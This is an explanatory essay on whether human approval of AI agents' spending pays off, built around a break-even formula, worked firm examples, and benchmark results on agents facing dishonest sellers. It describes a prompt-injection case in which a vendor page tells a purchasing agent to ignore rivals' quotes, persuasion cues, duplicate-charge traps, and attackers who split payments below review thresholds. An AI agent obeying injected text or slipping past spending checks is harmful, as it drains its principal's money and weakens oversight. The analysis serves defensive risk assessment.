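# Do error and fraud losses make human approval of AI agents' spending profitable?

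## What approving an agent's payment involves, and when it pays for itself

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts toward a goal a person or firm has set. Some agents can now spend money to order stock, shop for consumers, or buy data from other computers at a fraction of a cent per request. An agent's principal is the person or firm whose money it spends, and its spending authority is the power to commit or move that money. Under full delegation, the agent makes payments of any size without a person accepting them individually. Under human approval, a person must accept a specific payment before the agent makes it.

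Approving a payment takes someone's time and delays the purchase, but it stops some payments that should never have gone out. A short formula can compare that benefit with the time and delay. Its inputs are hard to measure, though, and most of the dispute over agents' spending is about them.

### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) compares some of the technical standards for how agents pay. x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol build payment into ordinary web requests, the Agentic Commerce Protocol coordinates checkout with a shop, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed records of what the user has authorized.

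Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a projector for no more than $500. AP2's *Flow Examples* includes a process for a user who stays at the screen. The agent contacts a shop's system and fills a cart. The shop returns a signed checkout that fixes the items and the price, and the agent picks a payment method from those that a credential provider, such as a wallet company, holds for the manager. The agent then creates a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. It sends both to a "trusted surface", which displays them and asks the manager to approve them with a fingerprint or similar proof of identity. If the manager approves, the trusted surface signs the mandates, the credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the purchase, and the shop compares the signed cart with its own before it starts the payment. The shop's payment processor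 checks the mandates again, and the agent receives receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from the trusted surface, which must run on ordinary deterministic code. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the agent should not control the screen where the user consents.

With the other route, the manager doesn't have to be present for the purchase. She signs a set of constraints in advance (a projector, $500 at most). The agent later finds a cart, signs it with its own key and presents both signatures. The credential provider and the shop check that the purchase fits the constraints. Either can return an error that requires the manager to come back and approve the finished cart herself.

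Only consent to the finished cart counts as human approval as defined above. A manager who sets a $500 ceiling but doesn't review the cart has delegated the purchase, subject to an automatic check. An automatic check is a fixed rule, run by software outside the model, that allows or refuses a payment. Reading the receipts at the end of the month is also useful, but it happens after the money is spent.

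*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that signatures are strong evidence of what someone signed but no evidence that the cart matched the request. If the agent picked a projector with the wrong connector and the manager pressed accept, the signature would show only that the manager approved the purchase.

Some payment systems leave little room to pause for human approval. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) studied payments over x402, where a server responds to a request with a price and the agent pays before it receives anything. There is no cart to review, and a person who wanted to approve payments would have to interrupt individual web requests.

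### Error, theft and manipulation

A bad payment is one that the principal would have refused if fully informed. It can result from a simple mistake, without any adversary. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, agents had to credit a customer for two returns. All four models tested deducted the processing fees when calculating the credits, then charged the fees again separately. Each step looked reasonable on its own, but together they left the customer $344.20 short.

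In theft by prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act for the attacker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer's purchasing agent that reads a vendor's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from the only vendor it now treats as available, at 20 percent above the market price, forty times before the monthly review.

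Manipulation persuades or misleads an agent into making a worse purchase without taking control of the agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for agents, likewise distinguishes injected text, which imitates system instructions and tries to override the agent's decision process, from appeals to authority, popularity or fear of loss, which leave that process running but bias its result. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this bias in money. They showed an AI shopper two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a one-sentence cue to the first (for instance, that over 10,000 customers had chosen it), and raised its price until the shopper picked it only half the time. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, six cues that each won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices were worth between 1.6 and 21.4 percent of the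 price.

Sellers can also ask for payment twice. In a test from *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), a simulated seller demanded a second $0.001 for a company filing that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again, but Claude Opus 5.5 declined.

Losses with different causes differ in size and in how they respond to defenses. A mistaken duplicate loses the whole second payment. A persuaded shopper gets the product but overpays, so only part of the price is lost. The manufacturer in the vendor-page story also loses only part of the price, even though the cause there is an injection. Unlike mistakes, attacks become more sophisticated when a firm improves its checks. However, it may be impossible to tell the cause from the payment record. Srivastava and Paul sort losses by who gains from them (the seller, the principal, an outsider or nobody), and their duplicate-charge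 detector caught both malicious and accidental duplicates but could not distinguish between them.

### The break-even rule

Let V be the amount of a payment and p the chance that it is bad. Let k be the part of V that is permanently lost if the payment is bad, after subtracting refunds and the value of whatever the buyer received. The loss share s is the part of that loss that falls on whoever decides whether to require approval. The catch rate q is the share of bad payments that the approver stops, and c is the cost of one review, including the cost of delay.

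If the agent pays alone, the decider can expect to lose p·k·s·V. With approval the expected loss shrinks to (1 − q)·p·k·s·V, but the decider also pays c. Subtracting one from the other, approval pays for itself when

q·p·k·s·V > c,

and so the break-even amount, the payment size above which approval saves the decider more than it costs, is

c / (q·p·k·s).

Banks have reasoned this way for some time. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derived the rule that a bank should stop a transfer and contact the customer when the probability of fraud exceeds the handling cost divided by the amount. Their example is a €1,000 transfer with a 10 percent chance of fraud. Letting it through costs €100 on average and handling it costs perhaps €10, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably legitimate. The break-even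 rule for agents reduces to this one when q, k and s all equal 1.

Their version has the advantage of giving each transfer its own probability. A firm that can score its agent's payments for risk therefore need not sort them by size alone, and a $100 payment to an unknown seller may need review more than a $1,000 payment to the usual one. The scores must be true probabilities, because the formula cannot use a score that only ranks payments by how suspicious they are.

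For very small payments, the rule can be applied without any data on p or q. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of $0.007 in their production data and assumed that a human review costs $1, about 143 times as much. Because none of q, p, k and s can exceed 1, reviewing payments of that size one by one would lose money even if every payment were bad and the reviewer caught them all. At that scale, a person can sensibly review only the agent's whole record, once there is enough evidence against the agent to justify a $1 review.

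The two less obvious terms, k and s, do a lot of work. Chen and colleagues settled their test purchases on a blockchain, where the transfer stays in place whatever the agent later concludes about it; k for a duplicate charge is then 1. For manipulation k is small. A buyer who pays 21.4 percent too much has lost about 18 percent of the payment, and one who pays 1.6 percent too much has lost under 2 percent. Break-even amounts rise to match, by a factor of between five and six in the first case and of more than sixty in the second. (Those premiums measure how far a cue can push the shopper. Sellers may charge less.)

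Private profit differs from benefit to society when the decider bears only a share, s, of the losses. A consumer whose bank refunds every bad payment has an s near zero and no financial reason to require approval, although somebody still bears the loss. In the *Bank-World* case, the customer bore the loss, not the bank. If the decider bears only a quarter of losses, the break-even amount is four times what it would be if they bore them all. For payments between those two amounts, approval would save more money than it costs, but the decider has no financial reason to require it.

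Counting gains and losses for society takes more than setting s to 1, because V omits harms to people who never agreed to the delegation. Darapaneni and colleagues list those whom a bad order can harm in this way, such as a rival vendor who loses the sale, or workers if the agent buys a poor version of something their safety depends on. But an overpayment transfers money to the seller rather than destroying it, so society can lose less than the buyer does. An approval policy can therefore be profitable but wasteful for society, or the reverse.

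### An example firm

In a hypothetical example, a firm's agent makes 9,000 payments of $20, 900 of $500 and 100 of $20,000 each month, for a total of $2.63 million. A review costs $2, which covers less than three minutes of a clerk's time at $50 an hour. The clerk catches 60 percent of bad payments. The firm recovers nothing and bears the whole loss, so k and s are both 1.

If one payment in 200 is bad (p = 0.5%), the break-even amount is 2 / (0.6 × 0.005), or $667. If one in 2,000 is bad (p = 0.05%), it is $6,667. The table shows the firm's monthly cost, which is the cost of review plus any remaining losses.

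| A person approves | Review cost | Losses left, p = 0.5% | Total, p = 0.5% | Losses left, p = 0.05% | Total, p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every payment | $20,000 | $5,260 | $25,260 | $526 | $20,526 |
| no payment | $0 | $13,150 | $13,150 | $1,315 | $1,315 |
| only the $20,000 payments | $200 | $7,150 | $7,350 | $715 | $915 |

Approving every payment is by far the worst policy in both cases, and would put a firm at a disadvantage against a rival that fully delegated. The cheapest of the three policies is to approve only the hundred largest payments, which make up 1 percent of the count and 76 percent of the money. Approving the $500 payments as well would cost $1,800 in reviews and prevent $1,350 of losses.

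The firm's gain from approval depends heavily on p. At the higher rate, approving the largest payments saves $5,800 a month compared with full delegation. At the lower rate it saves $400, which might be too little for a firm of this size to bother with. The case for approval weakens in direct proportion as agents make fewer mistakes.

The example also flatters approval, because it assumes that the clerk never refuses a good payment. Let r be the chance that she does and g the cost of each such refusal (a missed discount, a late delivery, the work of ordering again). Approval then pays only when

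q·p·k·s·V > c + (1 − p)·r·g.

A fixed g raises the break-even amount only a little, but a g that grows with the size of the payment has a larger effect. Suppose the clerk wrongly refuses 1 percent of good payments and each refusal costs 10 percent of the payment's value. At p = 0.5%, the break-even amount rises from $667 to about $1,000, and approving the largest payments still costs less than full delegation, at $9,340 a month against $13,150. At p = 0.05%, there is no break-even amount, because each additional dollar of payment size adds more in expected refusal costs than in prevented losses. Approval then loses money even on the $20,000 payments, costing $2,914 a month against $1,315 for full delegation.

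Refusals are a problem when good and bad payments look alike. Srivastava and Paul's automatic detector would have had to refuse roughly a fifth of legitimate payments to catch more of the sellers who charged 15 to 70 percent extra, because honest prices vary within much the same range. Even a correct refusal can cost money. In the duplicate-charge test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed by refusing the dishonest $0.001 request, but it then bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and so spent more than the model that failed.

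### When one mistake repeats

So far each payment has been a separate gamble. The forty bad orders in the vendor-page story were not separate; they had one cause, and they continued because nobody was looking. Darapaneni and colleagues built a model for this. Let a be the share of the agent's actions that no person reviews, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a number for how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

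T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a).

The first term is the cost of reviewing the rest. The second is the harm, and because a appears in it twice, harm grows faster than the share left unreviewed. Setting the slope of T to zero gives the cheapest unreviewed share:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

If h is at least as large as c, the formula gives zero or less, and a person should review everything. With no spread (β = 0), the cost is a straight line, so a person should review everything if h is above c and nothing if h is below c. This matches the break-even rule for an approver who misses nothing.

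The worked example in the preprint sets β at 1.5 and describes a low-stakes agent whose harm per action, h, is "a third of review cost", c. The stated optimum is 0.78, which means a person reviews about a fifth of actions. That figure assumes h is 0.3 of review cost. An exact third gives 0.67, which means a person reviews a third of actions, or 50% more, so a small change in h changes the answer considerably. Under the model's formula, full autonomy pays once h falls to c / (1 + 2β), which is a quarter of review cost at β = 1.5, although the preprint concludes that it does not pay even when harm is below review cost.

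The model assumes that reviewed actions do no harm. Including the catch rate q changes the optimal unreviewed share to (c − q·h) / (2βh). With p = 0.5% and β = 1.5, and each payment size treated as its own group, the example firm should still let the $20 payments through unreviewed, since their expected harm is 10 cents each, and the clerk should still review every $20,000 payment. The simple rule left all the $500 payments to the agent, but if errors among them spread this strongly, the cheapest policy is to review about 93 percent of them. At p = 0.05%, all the $500 payments should again go through unreviewed.

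Darapaneni and colleagues chose β = 1.5 to show the shape of the curve, and they write that nobody has estimated the model's parameters. The true value could be quite different. The argument that errors spread is sound, and it strengthens the case for human approval of mid-sized payments, but a firm cannot yet work out by how much.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, add the cost of human decisions to a penalty for errors in unreviewed ones, a similar sum but closer to real data. They applied their framework to a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases, from order to paid invoice. Their simulated agent learned from the earlier cases and handed a step to a person when the situation was rare, ambiguous or high in value. As they loosened the test for ambiguity, human interventions fell from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, and the share of cases handled correctly fell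 from 55.6 to 45.2 percent. A case counted as correct if the agent's unreviewed steps matched what the company had actually done next, which is a rough standard, since a different step might have been just as good. Steps that went to a person counted as correct automatically. The intervention counts still show that a purchase can need several human decisions before payment, so c for one payment may cover two or three reviews.

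### Adaptive attackers and ruinous losses

Both the break-even rule and the spreading model treat p and h as fixed quantities that the firm can look up, but an attacker who knows the firm's threshold will change them. If a person reviews only payments above $667, an attacker can take more than $20,000 in thirty-one payments of $650 without any review. Srivastava and Paul test this trick, called structuring, as well as sellers who raise their prices step by step, but their attacks do not adapt to the defense. They describe adaptive attackers as the harder and more realistic case. A patient seller can also shift an agent's spending history until an inflated price looks normal.

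Some thieves will also adapt by avoiding firms whose approvers are likely to stop them, so approval can lower p itself, a benefit that the catch rate does not include. A firm can also review a random sample of small payments, or cap the total that any one seller receives in a month, so that no payment size is safe for an attacker. Neither formula accounts for these measures.

Both formulas also omit the rare loss that ruins the firm, because they work with averages, and very different risks can have the same average. Take the example firm's hundred payments of $20,000 at p = 0.5%. If bad payments occur independently, the firm loses $20,000 about every second month, an average of $10,000 a month, which is easy to budget for. Now suppose all hundred payments depend on one supplier database, and each month there is a 0.5% chance that someone tampers with it and sends them all to a thief. The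 average loss is still $10,000 a month and the break-even amount is still $667. But the firm now loses $2 million at once, roughly every 17 years, and if it doesn't have $2 million to spare, it should pay a good deal more than the average loss to avoid that risk.

Approval might be worth far more against a loss of that kind than the formula implies, since the clerk has a hundred chances to notice it and needs to notice only once. At a 60 percent catch rate, the chance that she misses the first five is about 1 percent if her misses are independent. But if the poisoned entry looks right to her the first time, it will probably look right the next ninety-nine times too.

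## The three positions and the argument for each

People who accept the break-even rule can still disagree about agents' spending because they estimate its inputs differently. Some expect competition to drive out human approval. Others expect error and theft to cost so much that approval pays for itself. People in the middle would set limits on everything an agent spends but require human approval only for payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

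### Competition removes approval

The general argument comes from writers who fear the outcome they predict. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, applies three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection acts on a population if its members vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Firms' spending rules also meet these conditions. Firms differ in how much their agents may spend, they keep their rules from year to year or copy a rival's, and a rule that saves money helps the firm that uses it to grow.

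In a scenario that Hendrycks calls hypothetical, people check AI systems' work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to be more efficient. Later they give the systems open-ended goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose to their competitors. Hendrycks grants that firms have some economic reasons to want safe AI, but he thinks performance outweighs them. His evidence is the history of AI design, in which developers gave up programs with readable rules for more capable ones that nobody fully understands. Those developers did trade control for performance, but their case is not closely comparable to a firm losing customers because a clerk approved its orders.

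*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies with strict human oversight will face a "significant competitive disadvantage" and may eventually be unable to compete. A firm can copy software for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so investors favor businesses that can grow without hiring. Employers also owe taxes and safety duties for human staff, with few equivalents for AI. Once firms expect software to take over a job, they stop training people for it. Before a firm decides to do without human buyers, it could therefore already have lost the ones who know enough to judge a purchase.

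This argument might apply to the spending of two wholesalers that buy from the same suppliers. One has a clerk approve each order, and the other lets its agent pay without approval. The second saves the clerk's wages and gets the discounted stock that goes to whoever pays first. It cuts its prices or opens another warehouse, and the first wholesaler must either drop approval too or shrink. Speed could matter more than wages. If waiting for approval cost the example firm $200 a payment instead of $2, its break-even amount at the higher error rate would be about $67,000. That is more than any payment its agent makes, so full delegation would be its cheapest policy.

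Approval can also become less valuable while the rule requiring it stays in place. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to step in when it fails. A clerk who no longer buys anything herself forgets what a fair price is. The agent also produces plans and explanations faster than she can read them, and she tires of approving. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, a tired clerk's approvals will teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. In the break-even rule, the catch rate q falls as agents do more.

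These three researchers want developers and employers to redesign the clerk's job, not remove her. For example, she might write down her own judgment before seeing the agent's, or her employer might plant known errors to test whether she is still paying attention. The researchers support a premise of the competition argument but reject its conclusion.

Payment companies make a commercial version of the case. Visa warns that banks and other financial institutions that ignore agents may find themselves "competing for relevance". Visa earns money when people pay over its network, so it gains if agents buy more. A bank could also follow Visa's advice and keep human approval, by offering an agent that asks for approval before it buys.

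Some evidence suggests that firms and customers are in a hurry. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, reported that financial technology firms were moving ahead while large banks were still calling for standards. Meta's Muse agent had 10 million US downloads in 40 days, and its purchases averaged more than $200, according to Meta figures relayed by Birch (2026) in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*. Those figures show demand for agents that shop, but not how many of the purchases a person approved. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, some customers of major US banks have violated the terms of service by giving their passwords to agents that the banks have not vetted. If a bank insists on cautious rules, its customers may bypass them.

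Competition can remove approval only if the cost gap is large relative to profit margins. When one payment in 200 is bad, requiring human approval for every payment costs the example firm $12,110 a month more than requiring it for none. If the agent's purchases equal half the firm's revenue, the gap is about 0.23 percent of revenue. A firm with a 1 percent profit margin would lose nearly a quarter of its profit. A firm with a 10 percent margin would lose about 2 percent of its profit and might not notice.

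A small advantage also takes a long time to change a market. If firms that delegate hold 10 percent of a market and grow 1 percent a year relative to the rest, they need about 220 years to reach half of it. At 10 percent a year, they need about 23 years. Delegation can spread much faster if rivals copy it, but they will only copy it if they notice the advantage.

The argument also depends on losses being too small to close the gap, or too rare to affect which firms others copy. If each firm that fully delegates has a 0.5 percent chance of a ruinous theft each month, about 83 percent of them will still have avoided one after three years, so their rivals will see mostly successes. Competition could then spread full delegation even where it costs more than approval on average, at least until enough thefts have happened.

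*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also makes a more general criticism, that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume AI will progress without interruption. An interruption would matter for spending if it came while agents still made frequent mistakes, because the saving from removing approval would stop growing. It would matter less in markets where existing agents already buy well enough.

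### Losses make approval pay

The opposing argument is that delegating payments to agents raises p, the chance that a payment is bad. An attacker can hide one instruction in a product page and try it on every agent that reads the page. Where a person approves each payment, the attacker must fool that person as well. As firms remove human approvers, theft takes less work and pays better, so more thieves attempt it.

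Delegation also weakens some of banks' existing defenses. Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders' Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say* describes tools that monitor a customer's typing rhythm and mouse movements and block a transaction that seems to come from a bot. A customer's own shopping agent is also a bot, so until banks can tell legitimate agents from fraudulent ones, they must either block legitimate purchases or let more bots through.

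American Banker compares agentic commerce to the early years of online shopping, when the payments industry rushed to accept cards from buyers merchants couldn't see and built fraud controls afterward. Fraud cost the industry billions and took years to contain. According to the article, the industry is again putting payments first, building payment tools for agents more quickly than tools to verify who they are.

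Firms will not get some of the money back, because settled blockchain payments, unlike disputed card charges, cannot be reversed. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters with sellers who charged twice. Customers avoid firms that lose money this way, and lenders charge them more or turn them down, so approval saves a firm more than the stolen money.

ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest accept most of these premises. In September 2026 they warned that agents could bring more fraud, scams and disputes, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Criminals might hijack or impersonate agents, and some providers might favor payment methods with weaker safeguards. The banks also complained that it is unclear who is liable when a purchase goes wrong.

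Their proposals don't call for approval of every payment. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a Greek account of the banks' paper, describes voluntary principles that cover everything from purchases the customer approves at the end to purchases she never reviews. The banks want consumers to control what they have authorized and liability to fall where the risk or error arose. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* goes further, advising shoppers to require approval before every purchase where the settings allow, and to consider using an agent only for research where they don't.

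The banks have money at stake in the outcome. In their paper, they object to compulsory digital wallets and to higher charges for alternative providers, either of which could take business from them. NatWest's *Agentic Payments and the Rise of Delegated Commerce* mentions the bank's more than 20 million customers. In an article urging European banks to become the "control layer", the Payments Association expects whichever institution supplies the trust to win. But the banks would also profit if agent shopping grew, and according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, their paper describes customers as enthusiastic about its potential. The banks therefore have reasons to exaggerate the danger of their competitors' products and play down the danger of their own.

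Security specialists have similar interests. In World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, a group that writes authentication standards, calls for cryptographic proof that a human authorized an agent's purchases and set its limits. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* warns that adoption will slow without a security framework, and Mastercard sells access to the network that the framework would use. An insurer that pays for an agent's losses would also have reason to favor approval, though it profits when customers are worried enough about those losses to buy cover.

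The argument has some weak steps. If delegation only increases the number of payments, total fraud will rise but the break-even amount won't change. Approval becomes more worthwhile only if fraud affects a larger share of payments or each fraud causes a larger loss. The online shopping precedent is also ambiguous. Online sellers grew despite fraud, and part of the remedy was 3D Secure, a system that checks whether the buyer is the cardholder. It now lets many purchases through on automatic checks and prompts the buyer to confirm the riskier ones, which is closer to selective approval than to approval of everything.

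As for customers, NatWest found in its own research that trust would decide whether people adopt agent payments and that consumers want visibility and control. PYMNTS reports that 50 percent of Americans have bought something with AI's help, but only 24 percent would let an agent shop and pay. These attitudes to agents in general don't show that customers would leave a particular firm after a loss, which they may never hear about. Some banks do fear blame, however. Daniel Hartman, a banking lawyer quoted by Banker & Tradesman, described local banks that worry about their customers' trust even where the bank isn't liable. Such a bank may act as if its loss share, s, were higher than the law makes it.

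### A person approves only some payments

Supporters of selective approval accept that reviewing every payment wastes money. By the break-even rule, a review most easily covers its cost when the payment is large. It is also more likely to do so when the payment is irreversible, because k is higher, or unusual, because p is probably higher. Supporters therefore argue that firms should have reviewers check those payments and use automatic checks to limit the rest. Reviewers may also look harder at each payment if they see ten a day rather than five hundred, so q could rise as the number of reviews falls.

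Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, recommends something similar in its framework for AI agents. It asks organizations to set checkpoints for human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, or boundaries that users set. Microsoft, which sells approval tools for agents, has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues include such limits among their remedies because they consider expert attention scarce.

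*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives an example in which a purchasing agent reorders routine supplies on its own, within set parameters. When a supplier proposes an exclusive contract for several years, the contract exceeds the agent's threshold and goes to the procurement director. She sees the terms, the evidence about the supplier and the market, and the rules that sent the case to her, and she can approve, reject or change the deal. If negotiations with newly discovered suppliers repeatedly come close to the limits of the firm's confidentiality rules over a quarter, the system lowers the amount the agent may commit alone or requires a person to review every new supplier.

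*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) uses the example of financial firms whose agents buy market data or risk scores one request at a time. It argues that the savings come from faster purchases, less manual reconciliation and cheaper searching, "not from granting agents unconstrained discretion". If that is right, a firm gets most of the benefit of delegation while its agent still works within limits. Removing the last few approvals would then save the firm little, and the cost gap that the competition argument depends on would be small.

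Graduated oversight goes further by letting firms relax approval as an agent builds up a good record. This is sensible, but it closely resembles the start of the Hendrycks scenario, in which companies remove checks after months without a correction. The two differ in how much evidence the firm waits for.

The break-even rule gives a rough answer. If the firm bears the whole loss and recovers nothing, approval of a payment stops being worthwhile when q·p falls below c/V. A reviewer stops a bad payment with probability q·p each time, so the chance that she stops none in n payments is (1 − q·p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/(q·p). To be 95 percent confident that approval no longer pays, the firm therefore needs a clean run of about

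n = 3V / c

payments. The catch rate has dropped out of the formula, because what the firm observes and what approval saves both depend on q·p.

If each review costs $2, a firm needs a clean run of 750 payments to justify removing approval for $500 payments, which the example firm completes in under a month. For $20,000 payments it needs a run of 30,000, which takes 25 years at a hundred a month. A firm content with weaker evidence could stop reviewing sooner, but a new model or a new kind of attack would make the old record less informative. Graduated oversight can therefore justify removing approval quickly for mid-sized payments, but a few clean months do almost nothing to justify removing it for the largest ones.

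Selective approval also has weaknesses. Someone must decide which payments count as unusual, and a good forgery looks ordinary. Attackers can keep each theft below the threshold. It also depends on a few payments making up most of the spending, which is true of the example firm but not of an agent that makes a million one-cent purchases.

### Beating universal approval is not enough

Full delegation can be more profitable than human approval of every payment and still be less profitable than human approval of some payments. The competition argument usually compares only firms that follow one of the first two policies.

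Suppose that a firm's agent makes N payments with an average size of A, and that every payment has the same q, p, k, s and c. Let b be the break-even amount. Then

cost of approving everything − cost of approving nothing = N·c·(1 − A/b).

Full delegation costs less than universal approval if the average payment is below the break-even amount b, but it is the cheapest policy only if no payment exceeds b. At the example firm, b is $667, the average payment is $263 and the largest is $20,000, so full delegation costs less than universal approval but more than selective approval.

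Under Lewontin's conditions, selection favors whichever variant spreads fastest. If some firms require human approval only for large payments, and that rule is the cheapest, competition should spread selective approval and put pressure on both full delegation and universal approval. A defender of the competition argument has to explain why selective approval would lose.

There are some decent objections to selective approval. Any approval system has fixed costs for software and for staff who must be available. At the lower error rate, selective approval saves the example firm only $400 a month, so a $500 monthly subscription for approval software would make full delegation cheaper. Delays may also cost the most on large purchases. And managers may raise the threshold each quarter after far fewer than 3V/c clean payments in a row.

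The loss argument has a similar gap. High losses show that a firm should do something, but not that a person should approve payments. If the reviewer misses most of the bad payments, or an automatic check stops the same ones for a fraction of a cent, then human approval loses money however large the fraud losses are. And a good case for having a person approve a $20,000 payment doesn't carry over to a $20 one.

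### Where the positions part on the facts

Most of the disagreement comes down to facts that someone could measure.

- How often do agents make bad payments, and is the rate falling as models improve? A low enough rate makes full delegation the cheapest policy for almost any firm.
- Does the rate of fraud per payment rise when firms stop approving? The loss argument depends on it.
- What share of bad payments does a person catch, and does that share fall as agents do more? The prediction that oversight decays counts against selective approval too, unless fewer reviews keep reviewers alert.
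- What does a review cost once delay and wrongly refused purchases are included? If the answer is hundreds of dollars, the competition argument becomes much stronger.
- Can automatic checks stop the bad payments that a person would stop? If so, firms can keep limits on spending without keeping approvers.
- How much of a bad payment can the buyer recover, and who bears the rest? Someone who decides on approval but bears little of the loss will delegate too much.
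- Do customers, lenders and insurers treat firms differently according to how they control their agents? Without such a penalty, a firm saves only its own direct losses by approving payments.
- How large are the payments, and how thin are the margins? Both vary between markets, so competition could remove approval in one market and preserve it in another.

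## How often agents misspend, and how much has been lost

Approval pays for itself only if p, the chance that a payment is bad, is high enough. Researchers who test agents against dishonest sellers can count every mistake, but they usually risk only a few cents at a time. News reports and incident databases describe losses of up to several hundred thousand dollars, but they don't include how many payments similar agents made safely. An estimate of p for a $20,000 order therefore has to combine the test results with the reported losses.

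### Eighty purchasing tasks for twelve models

Chen and colleagues tested 12 AI models on the same 80 purchasing tasks. In a typical task, a client gave the agent a small budget and a question, such as the combined market value of several companies. The agent had to buy the data, work out the answer and submit an expense report. The agent paid real money in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, but the researchers simulated the sellers. Some sellers charged twice for the same item, quoted more than their listed price or delivered the wrong data. Software compared the charges with the quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report.

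Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those contained a money error, meaning a mistake in paying or in keeping to the budget. Money errors therefore occurred in about one run in eight, though the rate varied greatly between models. In the table, adversarial tasks are the 26 built around dishonest sellers, and the cost of a task includes computing power and data.

| Model | Tasks with a money error (of 80) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Share of traps that worked | Average cost of a task |
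|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 26 | 0% | $1.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 26 | 0% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0% | $0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 | 25 | 0.8% | $1.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 25 | 0.8% | $0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 | 20 | 2.4% | $1.97 |
| Beam 1.0 | 10 | 16 | 13.2% | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 7 | 8.0% | $0.44 |
| GLM 5.3 | 19 | 12 | 11.8% | $0.31 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 20 | 12 | 18.3% | $0.31 |
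| GPT-6 Luna | 26 | 2 | 28.1% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 9 | 31.4% | $0.28 |

Five models made no money errors, and three of them (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon) passed 79 of the 80 tasks.

The most effective trick was the repeat charge, which worked in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Quotes above the listed price worked in 60 of 343 encounters. Together these two tricks made up 112 of the 141 successful ones. Agents could have avoided most of these losses by checking their own receipts and the price list.

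A model that was good at ordinary purchasing still did badly against dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks that tested whether it could buy data within a tight budget, but only 7 of the 26 adversarial tasks. A firm that had tested it only with honest suppliers could have greatly underestimated p.

Switching to a more careful model can prevent money errors at little cost. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 19 cents more per task than GPT-6 Luna but made no money errors, while Luna made them in 32.5 percent of tasks. The extra cost is worth paying if the average error loses more than about 60 cents. Preventing errors would not justify the upgrade for a firm that buys filings for a tenth of a cent each, though Luna's failure on more than half of its tasks might. If a firm's agent pays $500 invoices, the firm should upgrade before paying anyone $2 to review each invoice.

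Chen and colleagues also estimate that agents waste between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100 spent. The money-error counts are a better guide to p, because the waste figures don't measure losses to bad payments. Half of the notional $100 goes to a separate set of research questions, where an answer that earns 80 of 100 marks counts as 20 percent wasted. That scoring accounts for $19.60 of Claude Fable 5.2's $21.0, and nearly all of the research money went to computing power rather than to sellers. On the payment tasks, a duplicate charge of $0.001 makes the whole run's cost count as waste.

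### How far a clean record goes

Eighty clean tasks are limited evidence of a very low error rate, because an agent that made a money error in 3.7 percent of tasks would still complete 80 without one about one time in twenty. Pooling the five clean models gives 400 tasks and lowers that 3.7 percent upper limit to about 0.75 percent. The pooled figure is a little too low because it leaves out the seven models that did badly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon also each accepted one wrong delivery that a fully informed client would have refused to pay for.

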